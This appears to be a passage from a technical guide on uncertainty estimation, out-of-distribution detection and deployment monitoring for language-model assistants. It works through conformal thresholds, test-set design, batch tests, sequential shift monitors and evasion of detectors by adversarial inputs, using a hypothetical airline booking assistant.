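Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that the main uncertainty methods for language models are just unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy groups a model's answers explicitly, while other methods estimate the number of groups from a graph of the similarities between answers. These methods measure how tightly the answers group together, but they can't determine whether the largest group is correct.

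The argument is less convincing for methods that prompt the model to judge whether its own answer is true. Chen and colleagues say these methods measure how close the answer is to regions of the hidden space where the model is confident. Their evidence is a plot of hidden states in which those with high and low confidence separate. Some separation is expected, because the model computes its confidence from its hidden states. The separation doesn't show that confidence is unrelated to correctness.

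The claim does not cover ensembles, because ensembles measure disagreement between models. The limitation still applies in a different form to Bayesian sampling of weights, even though the same exclusion would seem to cover it, because sampled models that all make the same mistake also agree with each other.

Bayesian uncertainty is supposed to measure what the data support, so high confidence in a falsehood is mathematically appropriate if the data support it. But this doesn't help users, who want to know whether the answer is true. Chen and colleagues reply to the Bayesian argument that a score is of little use for safety if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

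Earlier sections gave evidence that these methods can detect some factual errors. BLEUVar and comparisons of sampled answers both helped to find poor outputs, and Zhang and colleagues' Bayesian adapters separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.82. Consistency is useful evidence because a question often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so guesses tend to vary more.

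Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If 75% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones have low uncertainty, keeping only the low-uncertainty answers leaves 600 right and 50 wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, but the filter rejects 200 correct answers. It also doesn't flag the 50 errors that remain, and a user who knows about the filter may trust them more than before.

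Chen and colleagues are therefore right that a good average can hide dangerous errors. As with the ambiguous inputs in the previous section, a detector can have a good AUROC and still miss many cases. An AUROC of 0.82 is possible even if 36% of the wrong answers have the same distribution of scores as the right ones.

How much rejection helps also depends on the task. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores on Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2 across four tasks: staying faithful to a supplied text, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and declining to describe things that don't exist. Several scores were strongly related to errors in some settings, but the relationship was often weak, and the best scores varied by task and model. These models are several years old,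 so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Checks that don't rely on the model's uncertainty

A program can expose a confident error by retrieving passages about the answer and checking whether they support it. This is most useful for facts the model never learned or that have changed since training. It fails if the search finds nothing relevant, or if the sources repeat the same false claim as the training data. Retrieval also doesn't fix calculation errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. A web search is unlikely to help with that, but a one-line program can count the letters.

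Some outputs can be tested directly, without relying on the model's confidence. A program can run generated code or compare a calculated result with a known answer. Chen and colleagues recommend evaluating uncertainty scores on such tasks first, because they don't require another language model to decide what is correct. But code can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests leave out, and most prose has no comparable test.

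For longer texts, Chen and colleagues suggest splitting the output into single claims and checking each against search results, databases or, for logical claims, a theorem prover. Language models often do part of this work. Agnimo and colleagues graded long answers by using a language model to extract the claims and Llama 3.1 70B to compare them with Wikipedia passages. Mistakes by either model can make a false claim look supported.

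A separately trained verifier learns from examples of right and wrong answers, as the probes in *HACK* did. A probe trained on a dataset that wasn't built for a particular model was worse at finding that model's errors, so a new model may need new labels. Probes trained with one kind of prompt lost less than five percentage points when tested with the others, but the questions still came from the same datasets. A verifier has its own training distribution, so unfamiliar text may mislead it too.

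A second language model can also serve as a check. *HACK* compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer. After the prompt changed, both models failed on only 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. (The paper describes the denominator differently, but that description can't be right for TriviaQA, given the paper's error rates.) If each model made independent errors on 5% of the questions, the figure would be about 3%, so the models share more failures than expected by chance. Two models trained on similar web text may also have learned the same false claims.

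All these checks have to include answers with low uncertainty. In the example of 1,000 questions, checking only the 350 uncertain answers would find none of the 50 confident errors. Checking a random tenth of the 650 accepted answers would find about five of those errors and give a rough estimate of how many remain. Beyond that sample, it makes more sense to check the answers where a mistake could do the most harm. The booking assistant, for instance, should compare the destination and date with the customer's request before every payment, however closely its sampled models agree.

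## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A disagreement score becomes a detector once someone sets a threshold and decides what happens to inputs that score above it. Suppose an airline wants to flag requests that its booking assistant's training didn't cover. It would specify the reference data, decide what a flag triggers, hold out familiar requests for calibration, and set the threshold. It would then test the detector on distribution shifts it hadn't used for tuning, and monitor the detector after deployment.

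### Reference data and the action

The reference data determine which flags count as false alarms, so they need a more specific description than "normal requests". For example, "English requests sent through the booking page from January to June" makes it clear that a request in Spanish is OOD and that a rude one in English is not.

The number of false alarms the airline can tolerate depends on what the assistant does with a flagged request. Passing it to staff takes minutes of paid time, asking the customer to rephrase takes seconds, and logging it for later review doesn't delay the answer. If the assistant receives 1,000 requests a day and staff can check 60, a false-alarm rate of 5% would use up about 50 of those checks.

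### A threshold from 999 familiar requests

The airline next scores a set of familiar requests that it kept out of fine-tuning. Requests used in fine-tuning may have unusually low scores because the model has already fitted them.

With 999 calibration scores and a target of 5%, the conformal rule is to flag any new input that scores above the 950th smallest. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express such rules through a p-value. If high scores indicate unfamiliar inputs and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores, it is:

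$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

A request that scores above the 950th smallest calibration score has at most 49 calibration scores at or above its own, so its p-value is at most 50/1,000, or 5%. If the request comes from the same source as the calibration requests, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks (ignoring ties), and 50 of those ranks lead to a flag.

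This argument holds even if the score is poor. Random scores would also give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but they would catch only 5% of OOD inputs, so the rule doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate.

The false-alarm guarantee requires the calibration and new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Messages within one conversation usually aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) deals with a similar problem in robotics by calibrating on whole trajectories instead of single steps. The airline could likewise compute one score per conversation.

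The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the airline has only one. For a continuous score, the true false-alarm rate from a set of 999 scores follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, so about 95% of such sets give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. With only 99 scores, the true rate has about a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding 10%.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a stricter threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a target with a chosen probability. For 999 scores, a 5% target and 90% probability, the Beta distribution puts the threshold at the 959th smallest score. The average false-alarm rate then falls to 4.1%, and the detector catches somewhat fewer OOD inputs.

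### How many flags are right?

Suppose 100 of the next 10,000 requests are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and the FPR@95 is 60%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| ID | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Of the 535 flags, 40 are correct, or about 7%. Among accepted requests, the share of OOD inputs falls from 1% to about 0.6%. If 1,000 of the requests were OOD, the same detector would catch 400 and raise 450 false alarms, so 47% of its flags would be correct. AUROC and FPR@95 would not show this difference, because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are.

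The airline could try to directly limit the share of its flags that are wrong. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to conformal p-values, keeps this share at or below a chosen limit $\alpha$ on average. The procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values.

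In this example the procedure would probably flag nothing, which would satisfy its limit on wrong flags but detect no OOD requests. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and 10,000 requests, flagging $k$ of them requires p-values of at most $k/100{,}000$. The smallest possible p-value with 999 calibration scores is 0.001, so at least 100 requests would have to score above every calibration request. About ten familiar requests would do so by chance, so about 90 OOD requests would have to do so too. But only 40 OOD requests score above even the much lower 5% threshold.

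### Building the test set

Since calibration guarantees no detection rate, the airline has to measure one for each kind of input that matters.

| Part of the test set | Example | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Near shift | Requests for meal vouchers | The detector finds only obvious differences |
| Far shift | Film reviews or tax questions | Something basic is wrong, such as the direction of the score |
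| Ambiguous ID inputs | "Book me a flight to San José" | Ambiguity causes false alarms |
| Known confident errors | Requests for which the assistant confidently chose the wrong flight | The detector misses errors that simple confidence also misses |

Each part of the OOD test set needs its own result. *OpenAutoNLU* balances its OOD samples evenly across its grades of distance, so gibberish affects a pooled score as much as new classes close to the training data do. With equal numbers of near and far inputs, an AUROC of 0.60 on the near inputs and 1.00 on the far inputs gives a pooled AUROC of 0.80, which hides the weakness on near shifts.

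Li and colleagues identify ambiguous ID inputs and confidently misclassified OOD inputs as the two cases where uncertainty scores fail. A test set of clear bookings and obvious gibberish would contain neither. To test ambiguous inputs, the airline can write triplets like those Goloburda and colleagues built. For example, "Book the 9:40 to Lisbon on 3 May" has one correct response, "Book any morning flight to Lisbon on 3 May" may have several, and "Book the morning flight there" leaves out the destination and date. People should then check that nobody could answer the vague request without clarification.

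The airline can collect confident errors from complaints and spot checks of accepted answers. If it selected them for low disagreement, the detector would fail by construction, much as in *HACK*. It could instead select wrong answers with a high softmax probability from a single run, which would test whether sampling the weights improves detection. The softmax baseline can't do well on this subset, so a fair comparison of the two scores also needs a sample of ordinary errors.

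The detector should beat three simple baselines: the length of the text, a language identifier, and the highest softmax probability from one run. If the film reviews average 200 words and the bookings 12, length alone will separate them almost perfectly. Matching the two groups by length would show whether the disagreement score responds to anything else. A language identifier is a similar check for foreign text.

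Developers also need separate distribution shifts for tuning and for the final test. They might use text about meal vouchers to choose a score, a layer and a number of samples, then test on text about lost luggage and on film reviews. If they chose these settings on the test shifts, the result would overstate performance on new shifts.

The test set must also be large enough. If the detector catches 40 of 100 OOD requests, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 30% to 50%. Published figures also depend on the particular ID sample used to set the threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) shows that conformal p-values and measured false-positive rates are closely linked, and uses corrections for finite calibration sets.

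### How many samples to draw

More samples make a disagreement score less noisy, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose the exact scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and are one unit higher on OOD inputs. If drawing $M$ sets of weights adds independent noise with variance $4/M$, then:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1 + 4/M)}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The AUROC is 0.70 with five samples, 0.72 with ten and 0.75 with 50, and it can't exceed 0.76 with any number of samples. Going from ten samples to 50 takes five times as much computation and raises the AUROC by about 0.03. The noise level is invented, so a developer should plot the same curve for the real detector.

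Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues found that every sampling method was much slower than an ordinary adapter when they drew ten samples, because each sample requires its own run of the model. Peak memory hardly changed because they did the runs one after another. Running them in parallel would reduce the delay but not the total computation, and it would use more memory.

Even one extra pass can require too much computation. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which monitors language models that choose between options, includes a check that rotates the order of the options and measures how much the prediction changes. This doubles the computation needed for scoring, so the paper uses the check only for its model with 0.6 billion weights.

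The airline could save computation by scoring every request with a single model run and drawing ten samples only for the most suspicious 20%. This averages three runs per request instead of eleven. But if the first score accepts an unfamiliar request, the sampled models never run on it, so their disagreement can't correct the miss. The threshold must also apply to the combined procedure, for example by giving requests that skip the second stage the lowest possible score. In any design, calibration and deployment should use the same number of samples, because changing it changes the distribution of scores.

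If a flag blocks an answer, the customer has to wait for the samples. If it only adds the request to a log, the assistant can answer immediately and compute the score afterwards.

### Testing a batch instead of one input

An OOD score that is too weak to classify a single request can still provide strong evidence about a hundred requests taken together. Suppose OOD scores follow the same bell curve as ID scores, shifted up by half a standard deviation. The AUROC for a single input is then only about 0.64, and a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 13% of OOD inputs.

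The mean of 100 independent scores has a standard error of one tenth of a standard deviation. If all 100 inputs are OOD, their expected mean is five standard errors above the ID mean, and a test with the same false-alarm rate almost always detects the difference. If only ten are OOD, the expected difference is half a standard error, and the test again detects it only 13% of the time. A batch test therefore suits a change in most of the traffic, such as a new group of customers, rather than occasional odd requests.

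In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found the same pattern on images. Their best method compared a classifier's softmax outputs on new and familiar images, one class at a time, with a 5% significance level. It detected 54% of large shifts from 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect 54% of small ones. With 50 images, it detected 61% of shifts that affected every image and 24% of shifts that affected a tenth of them. With 1,000 images, it detected 54% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images.

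*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) applies variational inference to batches. Its method, D3M, makes only the last layer of a network random. For each sampled prediction, D3M computes the share of inputs in the batch whose predicted label differs from that of the averaged prediction, and it keeps the largest share. Repeating this on many batches of held-out ID data gives a reference distribution. A new batch triggers an alarm if its largest share reaches a high quantile of that distribution.

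At a 10% false-alarm level, D3M detected a subtle shift between two versions of a photograph collection in 40% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 50. On tissue slides from different hospitals, the rates were 89% and 99%. Results on a small table of heart-patient data varied widely between runs. None of the tests used text.

D3M measures ambiguity in the inputs as well as epistemic uncertainty. Samples from the last layer mostly agreed with the averaged prediction, so Nguyen, Shui and colleagues draw a label at random from each sample's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. With fixed weights, a model that gives every input a 60/40 split would still draw the less probable label about 40% of the time. A batch of ambiguous requests could therefore raise an alarm.

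Combining conformal p-values from a batch requires care because they all depend on the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual than it is. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence inflates the false-alarm rate of Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. With three new inputs per calibration score and large samples, the rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%, and for the worst tenth of calibration sets it exceeds 71%. They also give a corrected version of the test.

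### Monitoring after deployment

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on a new batch every day, would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Sequential monitors control how often false alarms occur over a whole stream.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat monitoring as a series of bets that the data have changed. Before each new input $x_t$, the monitor uses past inputs to choose a function $f_t$ that should be higher on changed data. It then updates its total winnings $W_t$, starting from zero:

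$$W_t = (1 + W_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t), \qquad r_t = f_t(x_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(z_i)$$

The $z_i$ are $m$ calibration inputs, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed and the calibration average is accurate, $r_t$ is zero on average, so the expected winnings grow by one unit per input. An alarm at $W_t \geq 1{,}000$ therefore comes after at least 1,000 inputs on average. For an assistant with 1,000 requests a day, this could mean a false alarm every day, so the airline would want a much higher limit.

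The guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows, although 30 inputs were enough in the experiments. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. In another, the model in a hospital's AI system for drafting clinical notes was updated. Monitors that learned what to measure detected both changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure. An average disagreement score is also a fixed measure, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test one. Their monitor could also generate readable descriptions of possible explanations, such as a drop in edits that removed unnecessary content from the notes.

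A real shift can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically clear difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes slanted differently. Their check suggested that this difference did no harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful only if it raises the model's loss too far above its normal level. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that a shift can even result from a model's success. For instance, if the assistant handles simple bookings well, customers may start sending it complicated ones.

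After an alarm, the airline can train a classifier to tell recent requests from reference requests, have staff label the requests it most confidently identifies as recent, and check the assistant's accuracy on them. Rabanser and colleagues used this method to separate harmful from harmless shifts with relatively few labels. If the shift is harmless, the airline can add checked examples to the reference data and recalibrate. Recalibrating automatically on all recent traffic would be risky because unfamiliar requests would enter the calibration set and raise the threshold.

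### Inputs chosen by an attacker

A detection rate on natural shifts is an average over inputs that were not chosen to evade the detector, but an attacker can search for inputs it misses. If a detector misses 1% of some kind of input, someone who submits 100 independent variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each response may need fewer attempts.

Any score also reduces a text to a few numbers, so many different texts get the same score. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss shifts for this reason, and they don't present it as a defence against worst-case attacks. Given sets of 500 images, the method detected 77% of the shifts they created by altering images to fool the classifier, but they didn't design those alterations to fool the shift detector too.

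Testing with people who try to evade the detector is more informative than adding another natural dataset, although it covers only the attacks they think of. The airline should also limit repeated attempts and keep safeguards that work when the detector fails, such as requiring customers to confirm payments.

### Symptoms and likely causes

- If the AUROC is far below 0.5, the score probably points the wrong way for this model, or the model copies unfamiliar text with confidence. Read some outputs before reversing the score.
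- If disagreement is zero on every input, dropout may be off or the random layers may have stopped affecting the output. Run one input several times and compare the raw probabilities.
- If false alarms exceed the target from the first day, the calibration data may overlap with the fine-tuning set, or deployment may use a different prompt or number of samples.
- If false alarms start near the target and rise over several months, ordinary requests have probably changed since calibration.
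- If far shifts are easy to detect but near shifts are close to chance, the model's features may not distinguish the new requests from familiar ones.
- If text length does as well as disagreement, the test shift may be too easy. Match the groups by length and test again.
- If most flags are on familiar requests with several valid responses, the score is picking up ambiguity.
- If accuracy falls but flags don't increase, the sampled models may share the same mistakes, or the correct answers may have changed while the requests stayed the same.
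- If batch alarms are frequent but single-input flags are on target, the inputs may not be independent, or the test may ignore the p-values' shared calibration set.
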